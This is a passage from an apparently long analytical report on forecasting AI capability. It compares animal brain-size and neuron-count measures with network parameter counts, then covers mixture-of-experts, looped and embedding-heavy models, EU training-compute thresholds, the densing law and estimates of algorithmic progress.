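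The scale also misses large differences between networks. GPT-3 and Chinchilla differ in P by only a factor of two, which Cannell regarded as tiny, but Chinchilla did much better on MMLU. Forecasting what next year's model will do requires predicting differences like that one.

The match between capacity and data is loose too. D is about the same as N for a cat, ten times N for a person and 1,000 times N for a worm. Cannell gave two values of each for AlexNet, because N depends on whether a filter used at many positions counts once or many times, and D depends on whether the pictures are compressed. AlexNet's ratio of D to N ranges from 2 to 1,000 depending on these choices. Since N varies by a factor of ten billion across the table, almost any two measures of size would appear to rise together.

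Cannell's full table includes the computers that ran the cryptocurrency Ethereum until 2022. They did about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 5,000 times the human figure, but no one would call them capable. He gave them zero capacity and zero data because they learned nothing. P is therefore useful only for systems that already learn efficiently, and a forecaster has to judge separately whether a system does.

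Cannell had claimed that Cotra's method couldn't explain progress up to 2022, because by her formula networks should have been nowhere near the vision of a primate. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who thought Cotra's inputs were too conservative, still thought her approach and Cannell's explained the past about equally well. He didn't accept that AI was already as impressive as a bee or a raven. He agreed that vision was Cannell's best example and asked him to work out the calculation in full.

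Kokotajlo found measuring data in bits new and interesting but wasn't convinced it was better than counting examples. He weakly agreed that comparing an animal's lifetime of learning with a network's training might be better than comparing their sizes. He was least impressed by Cannell's argument that AGI must be close because chips were nearing the physical limits that also constrain brains. Kokotajlo replied that people who expect AGI later mostly think brains have better algorithms, and more efficient chips would not change their minds. Cannell agreed there was a gap in algorithms but thought it was closing.

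Such comparisons are hard to settle. Cannell and Shah, for example, disagreed about whether VPT was as capable as a cat, and no one had a test that both a cat and VPT could take. Cannell first wrote that VPT played Minecraft as well as expert humans. When Shah told him this was false, he changed the claim to say that VPT could craft diamond tools, which takes a long series of steps. He still thought VPT was about as capable as a cat, because he doubted that a cat could learn those steps even if its brain were wired into the game. Shah rated VPT well below a cat, pointing out that simulated worlds are much less varied than the real one and that VPT might have memorised common human strategies.

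### Brain size in monkeys and apes

Researchers can give many animal species the same test and check whether larger brains perform better, without converting synapses into FLOP. The results depend on how they measure brain size.

The traditional measures are absolute brain size and relative brain size, which corrects for body size. A common relative measure, the encephalisation quotient (EQ), divides an animal's brain size by the size expected for a typical mammal of the same weight. The reasoning is that a large body needs more brain to run it, so only the surplus is available for thinking.

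In monkeys and apes, absolute brain size is the better predictor of cognitive performance. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, combined the results of many experiments on nonhuman primates. Some species did consistently better than others across a broad range of tasks, so the team could give each species a general score. In a 2007 study, they compared eight measures of brain size with those scores. According to Grand Valley State University, where Deaner worked, overall brain size and overall neocortex size predicted the scores best, which surprised the researchers.

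Deaner thought that some correction for body size is probably necessary, but that a full one is a mistake. In *Bigger is smarter* (2007), a news report on the study, he points out that elephants and whales have bigger brains than people, and that men generally have bigger brains than women without a consistent difference in IQ. *A farewell to EQ* proposes a smaller correction, based on differences between males and females of the same species. If one animal weighs twice as much as another, its brain should be about 20% larger just to run the bigger body. Brain sizes corrected this way fit the results of cognitive tests better than EQ does.

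The primate scores are too imprecise to show which measure of size predicts them best. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* finds that body size appears to predict Deaner's scores better than brain size does, and describes the data as neither accurate nor comprehensive. This is probably because body size, brain size and neocortex size rise together in primates, so a rough set of scores can't separate their effects. A heavier body is unlikely to make an animal smarter in itself. Parameter count, FLOP per token and file size are just as hard to separate within one family of dense models.

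### Two tests of self-control

A much larger experiment seemed to extend the result beyond primates. In 2014, MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes them:

- In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps it for a transparent one. The animal fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the side.
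- In the A-not-B task, an animal learns that food is always in the same place. The experimenter then moves the food while the animal watches, and the animal fails if it looks in the old place.

Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of performance in MacLean's study, and group size was not a strong predictor. But *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reports that the link with brain size in MacLean's data is significant only among monkeys and apes. Among the other mammals, a link as strong as the one observed would occur by chance about 71% of the time. Monkeys and apes were also the only animals that clearly did better than guessing on the A-not-B task, which was probably too hard for the others to show any effect of brain size.

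MacLean's study also included very few birds, which turned out to be the hardest case for brain volume as a predictor. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that the three birds match great apes on the cylinder task despite having far smaller brains. Brain volume did predict which birds would do better than other birds, as Chappell (2016) explains in *Bird brains*, but it failed in comparisons between birds and primates.

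### Neurons instead of volume

The most likely reason is that birds fit more neurons into the same space. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), by Olkowicz and colleagues, reports that the brains of parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, had on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. Crows and parrots also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. As a result, large parrots and crows have at least as many forebrain neurons as some monkeys with much bigger brains.

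The neuron counts of songbirds and parrots overlap with those of many primates. *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* (Lewis, 2016) gives ranges of 136 million to 2.17 billion for songbirds and 227 million to 3.14 billion for parrots. Lewis describes these as forebrain neurons, but they appear to be whole-brain counts.

Elephants rank above people by brain volume or total neurons, but below them by neurons in the cortex or pallium. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a human one. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, leaving only about 6 billion for the rest of the brain, including the cortex. A person has about 16 billion in the cortex alone.

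The number of neurons in the cortex or pallium is the best single measure for comparing distantly related groups of animals. It accounts for the success of crows and ranks elephants more plausibly. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites supporting evidence from a survey in which birds that invent new behaviours more often tended to have more of these neurons. Innovation also rose with absolute and relative brain size, so the survey doesn't show that neuron count is the only measure worth using. Among monkeys and apes, absolute brain size is about as good and much easier to obtain.

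*Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* argues that the evidence linking neuron counts to cognitive ability remains ambiguous even in primates, the most studied group. If more neurons led to better thinking, the effect should also appear within a species. It did in guppies bred for different brain sizes, but not in laboratory mice. In humans, estimates of neuron number correlate moderately with test performance, and the correlation differs considerably between men and women.

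### How the choice of task changes the answer

Small songbirds are a problem for both brain volume and neuron count as proxies for capability. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018) found in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* that great tits passed the cylinder task 80% of the time, nearly as often as crows and apes. But a great tit's brain has 3% of the volume of a raven's and 0.1% of a chimpanzee's, and packing neurons more tightly can make up only a small part of that difference.

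Great tits score almost as well as chimpanzees on the cylinder task, more likely because the task is too easy to tell them apart than because they think almost as well. No animal can score above 100%, so a much cleverer animal can't score much higher than one that already does well. Shor's comparison had the opposite problem, since blurry pictures may have limited the bees to 60% however well they could classify.

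Results from parrots cast further doubt on the cylinder task. Parrots are among the best animals at turning down a small reward now to get a better one later, which is usually considered a harder form of self-control. They also have more neurons than most other birds. Yet they did so poorly on the cylinder task that *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor* questions whether the task measures what it is supposed to.

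Performance on other tasks is linked to other measures of the brain. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review, describes a study of 39 carnivore species in which relative brain size predicted success at solving problems. In another study, dog breeds with larger brains were better at holding back an action. The reviewers say the link between brain size and cognition remains highly controversial after decades of research.

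Deaner and colleagues combined many experiments into one broad score, so flaws in any single task affect it less. The score favours absolute brain size as a predictor, but it covers only primates, and no comparable set of scores covers birds, elephants and insects together. A forecaster who puts a bee, a raven and a network on one scale has even less evidence, usually a single task for each pair.

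## Models in which parameters and computation come apart

Networks can be hard to compare with one another as well as with animals. In a dense model, the parameter count determines both memory use and computation, but this is not true of many newer models. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small share of its parameters on each token, while a looped model runs each token through the same parameters many times. A forecaster has to choose whether to measure the size of such a model by its parameters or by its computation per token.

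### How a mixture-of-experts layer routes a token

A transformer alternates attention with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, some or all of the feed-forward layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

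1. The token arrives at the layer as a list of numbers, x.
2. The router multiplies x by a matrix of learned parameters, which gives one score per expert.
3. The layer keeps the K experts with the highest scores and skips the others.
4. Each chosen expert processes x, and the layer adds up the results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

Training adjusts the router along with the experts. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use so that the router spreads tokens across all the experts.

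A token can go to different experts in each layer, and the next token may go to different ones. The computer therefore has to keep every expert available, although it runs only a few at a time. This is why the model has two parameter counts. The total count includes all the experts, and the active count includes only those that process a given token. Both counts include the parts that every token passes through.

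DeepSeek (2024) reports that DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), the router picks 8 of 256 experts, and a shared expert also processes every token. Each token therefore uses 9 of 257 experts, or 3.5%, but 5.5% of all parameters. The second percentage is higher because every token also uses attention and the other parts of the model outside the experts. These figures imply that the experts contain about 657 billion parameters and the rest of the model about 14 billion.

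### Training compute and the EU threshold

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives very different answers for the two counts:

- active parameters: 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- total parameters: 6 × (6.71 × 10¹¹) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

One calculation therefore puts DeepSeek-V3 below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the other puts it at six times the threshold. The provider of a model above the threshold has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

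The lower figure is correct because the Act counts operations, and an expert that the router skips performs none. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the total parameter count in their version of the formula, but offer that formula only for some dense language models. For other networks, the general method is to multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For DeepSeek-V3, this means counting only the experts that run.

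The guidelines also allow an estimate from hardware, which doesn't require a parameter count. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. A comment in *artemium's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s and a peak of 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and assumes 40% utilisation, for a total of 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even at 100% utilisation, the chips could have done 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a quarter of the figure from total parameters.

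The hardware estimate is 70% higher than the one from active parameters, probably because the chips ran at less than 40% of their peak. The 6ND rule also leaves out the computation for attention. The Commission also counts fine-tuning and the generation of non-public training data toward the threshold, but these would have to triple the total for DeepSeek-V3 to exceed it.

Training compute is not a good measure of risk, even when calculated correctly. Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold. Yet DeepSeek-V3 outperformed it on most tests in DeepSeek's own comparison. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, still calls training compute the best proxy available before a model is deployed. It recommends using compute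 only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, since better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

### An effective parameter count

Clark and colleagues wanted a single number that would put dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same scale. They trained 168 models in six sizes, with up to 512 experts and three routing methods. The largest had about 200 billion parameters in total. Every model read 130 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the loss L:

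log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

N is the number of active parameters. Ê is the number of experts, adjusted because the benefit of adding more eventually levels off. With 128 experts, for instance, Ê is about 91 for the best routing method. The effective parameter count N̄ is the size of a dense model with the same loss:

N̄ = N^(α(Ê)/α(E₀)) × (Ê/E₀)^(b/α(E₀)), where α(E) = a + c log E

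E₀ is the value of Ê for a dense model, about 1.85. For the best method, a is −0.082, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009, with logarithms to base 10. These constants give the following values for 128 experts:

| Active parameters | Effective parameters | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 126 million | 8.4 times |
| 370 million | 1.7 billion | 4.5 times |
| 37 billion (extrapolated) | 70 billion | 1.9 times |

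The gain from adding experts shrinks with model size because c is positive. The formula predicts no gain at 937 billion active parameters.

That prediction depends on the amount of training data. Clark and colleagues warn that their numbers hold only for 130 billion tokens, and they expect the cutoff to rise with more tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on over 100 times as much text, and it competes with dense models that have several times the 70 billion parameters in the table. It also has smaller experts and activates more of them, so it isn't a clean test of the formula. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) summarises later research that attributed the shrinking gain partly to the fixed number of tokens and fixed expert size.

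It may be more useful to forecasters that Clark's team could predict loss from computation per token and total parameters together, with little need for other details of the design. The team varied how many experts each token used and how many layers had experts. Each change altered the fit in terms of N and the number of experts, but the models fell on nearly the same curves when the team used computation per token and total parameters instead.

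### Which count predicts loss?

*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* extended this approach by also varying the amount of training data. It used more than 280 training runs, covering models with 1 to 32 experts, up to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 5 billion total parameters, with one expert active per token. The next table shows the best models for a budget of 10²² FLOP. The total sizes and losses are calculated from the paper's formulas, and the larger totals far exceed those of the models it tested.

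| Experts | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 18.8 billion | 18.8 billion | 89 billion | 2.16 |
| 8 | 14.4 billion | 82 billion | 116 billion | 2.11 |
| 32 | 12.2 billion | 266 billion | 137 billion | 2.07 |

Loss falls as total parameters rise, even though active parameters fall. A forecaster who ranked these three models by active parameters would get the order backwards. Using fewer active parameters per token leaves compute for training on more tokens, and the extra experts give the model more capacity to learn from them.

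The total parameter count isn't a good measure of size either. One model in the study had 321 million active parameters and 5 billion in total, and was trained on 16 billion tokens. According to the fitted formula, a dense model would need about 935 million parameters to reach the same loss on the same data. That is about three times the active count but less than a fifth of the total. Clark's formula gives 960 million for the same design, which is close given that it was derived from different data and much longer training runs.

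The study also compared models with equal training compute and the same total of 1.1 billion parameters. Models with two and four experts reached a lower loss than a dense model, despite using 36% and 61% less computation per token, respectively. Having fewer active parameters helped because it let them train on more data with the same compute. When memory is limited and compute is plentiful, however, a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token, can be the better choice. For a model that has to fit on a single chip with 80 GB of memory, *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* recommends at least 32 experts at 10²¹ FLOP, eight at 10²³ and a dense model at 10²⁴.

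Abnar and colleagues, most of them at Apple, varied total parameters, training compute and sparsity, which they define as the share of inactive experts. Their models ranged from dense to 98% sparse. At each compute budget, the best sparse models had more total parameters, fewer active ones and lower loss than the best dense models. For each total parameter count there was a best level of sparsity, which was higher for larger totals. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern from separate training runs, using a different definition of sparsity.

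Total parameters predict loss better than active parameters do among models that each make the best use of the same compute. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, both counts matter, and the effective size lies between them. These results don't account for memory use or data movement between chips, which tend to grow with the number of experts.

### Reasoning and recall

Two models with the same loss can still differ in what they do well. Abnar and colleagues tested their models with a few worked examples in the prompt. Scores on language understanding, common sense and world knowledge followed loss closely, whatever the sparsity. But on reading comprehension tests such as SQuAD, where the question comes with a passage containing the answer, denser models did better than sparser models with the same loss.

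The most natural explanation is that these questions depend on how much processing the model does, so the extra stored parameters help less. The researchers suggest this too but say it needs more analysis. They also had the models write out their reasoning before answering, which adds computation but no parameters. Mixture-of-experts models gained more from this than dense models with similar active parameter counts. This fits the explanation, although the models were small and reading comprehension is only a rough test of reasoning.

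An earlier study by Jelassi and colleagues, which Abnar's group summarises, similarly found that adding experts kept improving memorisation, while reasoning levelled off and fell behind that of dense models with the same total parameters. Total parameters therefore seem to be the better guide to memorisation, and computation per token the better guide to reasoning.

### Using the same parameters more than once

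Looped models add computation without adding parameters. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes the basic design, in which one part of the network turns the input into a list of numbers, a central block updates that list several times using the same parameters, and a final part produces the answer. The number of loops can change after training.

Geiping and colleagues trained the best-known example, the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn, on 800 billion tokens and described it in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that Huginn can run up to 50 loops per token, and that it then does about as much computation as a dense model with 50 billion parameters. This is about 100 billion FLOP per token, while the 2N rule would give 7 billion for Huginn's parameter count. At 16 bits per parameter, Huginn's file takes up 7 GB, compared with 100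 GB for the dense model.

More loops greatly improved Huginn's performance on reasoning tests. Since its parameters stayed the same, the improvement must have come from the extra computation. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between two separately trained models. But the result doesn't show that Huginn matches a good dense model with 50 billion parameters, and *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* calls the model a proof of concept.

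Neither parameter count reflects the extra time and memory that looping requires. The loops run one after another, so 50 loops take about 50 times as long as one. In a standard implementation, the memory for earlier tokens also grows with each loop, according to *LoopCoder-v2*. The 6ND rule underestimates the training compute of a looped model because it counts each parameter only once per token.

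*Beyond Training* (2026) compares rules based on training compute, including the EU's and a now-revoked US reporting rule, and finds that none places obligations on the computation used to run a model. A user could therefore make a looped model better at reasoning after release by running more loops, without changing its position relative to any threshold.

The extra computation can also run side by side. *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (2025) studies a method that makes several slightly different versions of an input, runs them all through the same parameters and combines the results. Suppose each of P streams follows the Chinchilla formula, with a loss of A/N^α from its finite size. If the streams made independent errors, combining them would divide that loss by P, which is equivalent to this increase in size:

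effective parameters = N × P^(1/α)

With α at 0.348, two independent streams would have the same effect as about seven times as many parameters. Streams that share all their parameters make many of the same mistakes, so the paper multiplies the result by a diversity factor, which shrinks as the errors become more alike. In training runs with up to eight streams, the effective size grew only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of streams. The method still used much less additional memory than a larger model with the same improvement. Computation overstates the effective size of these models, because eight streams use about eight times as much computation but help far less than eight times as many parameters would.

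### Parameters in lookup tables

A model can also have parameters that take almost no computation to use, such as those in its embedding table. Google's Gemma 3n, released in 2025 for phones and laptops, adds a table of this kind to every layer. The device can keep these tables in ordinary memory and fetch rows as needed, which leaves the faster memory for the rest of the network.

Google labels the two versions E2B and E4B, where E stands for "effective". E4B has about 8 billion parameters, but only about 4 billion need to be in fast memory. E2B has about 5 billion and needs about 2 billion there. Google's "effective" number describes memory use, whereas Clark's is the size of a dense model that performs equally well. A forecaster who treats E4B as a 4-billion-parameter model will get its computation about right but will leave out half of its trained parameters.

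### Choosing a count

The following table compares the three kinds of model. The last column gives the size of a dense model that would do the same amount of computation per token.

| Model | Total parameters | Equivalent dense size by computation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Huginn, at its highest setting | 3.5 billion | about 50 billion |
| Gemma 3n E4B | about 8 billion | about 4 billion |

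Total parameter count is the right measure for estimating file size. It is also a better starting point than computation per token for estimating how much a model knows, provided the model was trained on enough data to use its capacity. Computation per token is the right basis for estimating training compute and much of the cost of running a model, and it is probably the better guide to how well a model reasons. If a model writes out its reasoning, a forecaster also has to multiply computation per token by the number of tokens generated, which can vary far more between questions than parameter count does between models.

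A forecaster often has evidence for only one of the two parameter counts, active or total. Dividing a model's training compute by six times its training tokens gives the active count, but not the number of other experts in the model. Two models with the same training compute and data could differ in total size by a factor of ten or more.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show how wide the gap has become:

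| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 46.7 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% |

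*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments at the Chinese company Tencent and the University of Macau, finds that the best share of parameters to activate falls as the total grows. This is a reason to expect the gap between total and active parameters to widen further. Kimi K2 has about 21 times as many total parameters as Mixtral but only 2.5 times as many active ones, so estimates of how much open models grew in the 19 months between their releases depend almost entirely on which count is used.

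## How much capability a given parameter count buys over time

Developers keep getting better performance out of models of a given size, so the same parameter count can go with much greater capability a year later. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every 3.3 months. At that rate, a parameter count is a poor guide to capability without the model's release date.

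### From benchmark scores to an effective size

The team defined a model's capability density as its effective parameter count divided by its actual one. The effective count is the size at which a reference model would get the same benchmark scores. (Clark and colleagues matched loss instead.) The calculation has four steps:

1. Train six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. Fit their loss to the formula L = a/N^α + b/D^β. The loss covers only the answers to benchmark questions, including reasoning steps that GPT-4o wrote for them.
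2. Fit an S-shaped curve from loss to benchmark score. Most of the small models do no better than guessing, so this step uses larger, well-trained models.
3. Take the score of the model under study, find the matching loss on the curve, and solve the first formula for N with D fixed at 1 trillion tokens.
4. Divide that N by the model's actual parameter count.

A model with 4 billion parameters has a density of 3 if it scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model would. To check the second step, the team fitted the curve to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and it gave good predictions of the scores of two models with tens of billions.

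Xiao and colleagues applied the method to 29 open models released since Meta's Llama-1 in February 2023. They used the benchmarks MMLU, BBH (logic problems), MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming). Llama-1 had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density over time. Its slope is 0.0073 per day, so the highest density doubles every 95 days. The paper rounds the slope to 0.007, which gives its headline doubling time of 3.3 months, and the later journal version gives about 3.5 months.

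For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B came out four months after Mistral-7B and performed about as well with 35% of the parameters, compared with the 40% that the 95-day rate predicts.

With a doubling time of 3.3 months, capability per parameter doubles about 3.6 times a year (12/3.3). A year after the release of a 70-billion-parameter model, a model 12.4 times smaller, with about 5.6 billion parameters, should be able to match it. The next table extends the calculation.

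| Time since the 70-billion model | Size needed, doubling every 3.3 months | Size needed, doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.6 billion | 6.5 billion |
| 2 years | 450 million | 600 million |
| 3 years | 36 million | 56 million |

The last row is hard to believe. A model with 36 million parameters would have to answer MMLU's questions from a 73 MB file. Factual recall also shows no such trend in later tests. The law describes less than two years of releases, and it can't hold for many more years.

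### How the method affects the rate

The result depends on the reference models. If the reference family needed half as many parameters for every score, every density would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. A family with a different exponent would change both. Ignoring the data term, if α were 0.30 instead of 0.35, the same improvement in loss would correspond to a doubling every 81 days instead of every 95.

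The method also extrapolates far beyond its reference models. None of them was trained on more than about 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the 1 trillion in the formula. Gemma-2-9B's effective size of about 27 billion parameters is 33 times the size of the largest reference model. Kaplan's group made errors when they extrapolated from small models, and the same could happen here.

MiniCPM-3-4B is three times as dense as the reference models, but the team trained those models on MiniCPM-3-4B's own training text, so better text can't easily explain the difference. Longer training and a different design might explain it, or the extrapolation might be wrong. The team also has a stake in the measure because it develops the MiniCPM models, which Tsinghua University promotes for their high density.

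Fitting only the record-holders biases the trend upward. A record can't fall, so it tends to rise as developers release more models, even if the typical model doesn't improve. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, was one of the best open models of its time but did not have the highest density. The law therefore gives a forecaster who knows only a model's size and date something like an upper limit on performance.

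Models whose training data contained the test questions are especially likely to set records. Xiao and colleagues excluded models with extra tuning for this reason, but they acknowledge that many developers mix similar data into pretraining. They also relied mainly on scores that developers reported themselves. Because performance rises slowly with size, a small boost can be equivalent to a large increase in parameters. By the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss by 0.01 is equivalent to adding 19% more parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model and 46% more to a 70-billion-parameter one. Apparent gains from contamination or from errors in the fit are not real gains in capability per parameter.

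### Longer training

Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to more and better training data. Meta trained Llama-1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of how much the extra tokens contribute by themselves, with no improvement in the text or the design:

| Parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens | Size with the same loss after 1 trillion tokens | Density from longer training alone |
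|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 23 billion | 2.9 |
| 70 billion | 1.5 trillion | 21 |
| 405 billion | no size is large enough | undefined |

Researchers fitted this formula to much smaller models and to ordinary text, so the exact numbers would differ for the loss that Xiao's group used. Their formula also has the problem shown in the last row. With the training data fixed at 1 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large reference model would still have some loss, and as a real model's loss approaches that level, its effective size grows without limit.

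Longer training increases capability per parameter, which benefits anyone who runs the model, but it requires more compute from the developer. By these figures, training the 8-billion-parameter model takes five times as much compute as training the 23-billion-parameter model with the same loss. The smaller model then needs about a third as much compute per token to run, so the savings offset the extra training compute after about 19 trillion tokens of use.

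The 70-billion-parameter example can be split up in the same way. Suppose the larger model is Chinchilla, and a developer trains the 5.6-billion-parameter model that should match it a year later on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula, the longer training makes the small model equivalent to one with about 11.5 billion parameters trained on as much data as Chinchilla. Better text, better design or inflated scores would have to account for the remaining factor of six. Training the small model would take 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, only 15% less than Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³, even though it has about one-twelfth as many parameters.

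### Distillation and reasoning

Developers also improve small models through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that distillation is the main reason running a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. Small models trained this way improve as the largest models improve.

Xiao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They compared several pruned or distilled models with the larger models they came from, and only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its parent. They suspect the others had too little training. But the two findings are compatible. Suppose a parent has a density of 2, its student has 1.5, and the best model of the student's size a year earlier had 0.5. The student is less dense than its parent but three times as dense as the earlier model. Distillation can therefore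 produce a real gain per parameter, but it requires a larger model that has already been trained.

Prices suggest that the densing law overstates the trend. Xiao's group notes that a million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20 in December 2022, while a better model cost $0.075 in August 2024, a 267-fold drop. The group acknowledges that better software for running models contributed. Byrnes cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that used only open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. It found an improvement of about threefold per year, compared with 11- or 12-fold under the densing law. The two studies measure different things, but if models of equal quality were shrinking 12-fold every year, the cost of running them should have fallen by more than threefold a year.

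Reasoning also shifts compute to run time. According to oaoage, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A density based on such scores would rise even if the parameter count stayed the same. If a model with 7 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem that a 70-billion-parameter model solves in 500, the small model uses 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP by the 2N rule, twice as much as the large one.

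The densing law mostly avoids this problem because it covers only base models with short prompts. Xiao and colleagues suggest that future versions divide effective FLOP per answer by actual FLOP per answer, so that the extra tokens would lower the ratio.

### Progress per unit of compute

Training compute captures the cost of extra tokens, so several researchers have measured progress by how much less of it developers need each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that capability C depends on training compute F as follows:

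C = k log F + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average over three generations of Llama models, which were used because models within a generation share the same training method and differ mainly in compute. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 per year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 per year. The capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units per year, so more than half of the improvement would have happened without any growth in compute.

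The factor of six is very uncertain. The central estimates are five and four for the first two Llama generations and 20 for Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50. They left out distilled models because a model's own training run doesn't include the compute used for its teacher.

Byrnes thinks much of this kind of progress didn't come from better algorithms in the usual sense. He gives most credit to the switch to transformers around 2018 and the Chinchilla correction in 2022. Apart from those, he estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10, or about 30% per year. Mixture-of-experts designs account for a factor of two or three of that. He attributes the rest of the progress to better data, longer context, software tuned to particular hardware, and new abilities such as reasoning, which he doesn't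 think efficiency can measure. He expects gains from hardware tuning to reach a ceiling because chip utilization can't exceed 100%.

As a rough check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the saving could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning and 8 from better data. He stresses that he isn't an expert on training language models, and the split is a guess, but it shows how a large saving can come mostly from sources other than the learning algorithm.

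He also argues that some estimates count old inventions as new progress. Transformers improve on earlier networks by a larger factor at larger scales. If developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger, some ways of measuring progress would still have shown steady algorithmic gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, an apparent gain of about threefold. At the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the new methods might match what the old ones did with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5. Davidson expects the difference to be small for companies that measure progress every few months. It could be much larger for a forecast that covers ten years of growth, and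 Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test for this effect.

### Anthropic's figures for Claude

Correcting a compute figure also requires knowing how much compute was used. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and Kaplan wrote in December that public estimates had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he credits rapid algorithmic progress. According to backslashN, the compute total includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic hasn't simply moved the compute to a later stage of training.

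According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish similarly said that compute tracks the capability frontier less closely than outsiders expect, and that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026.

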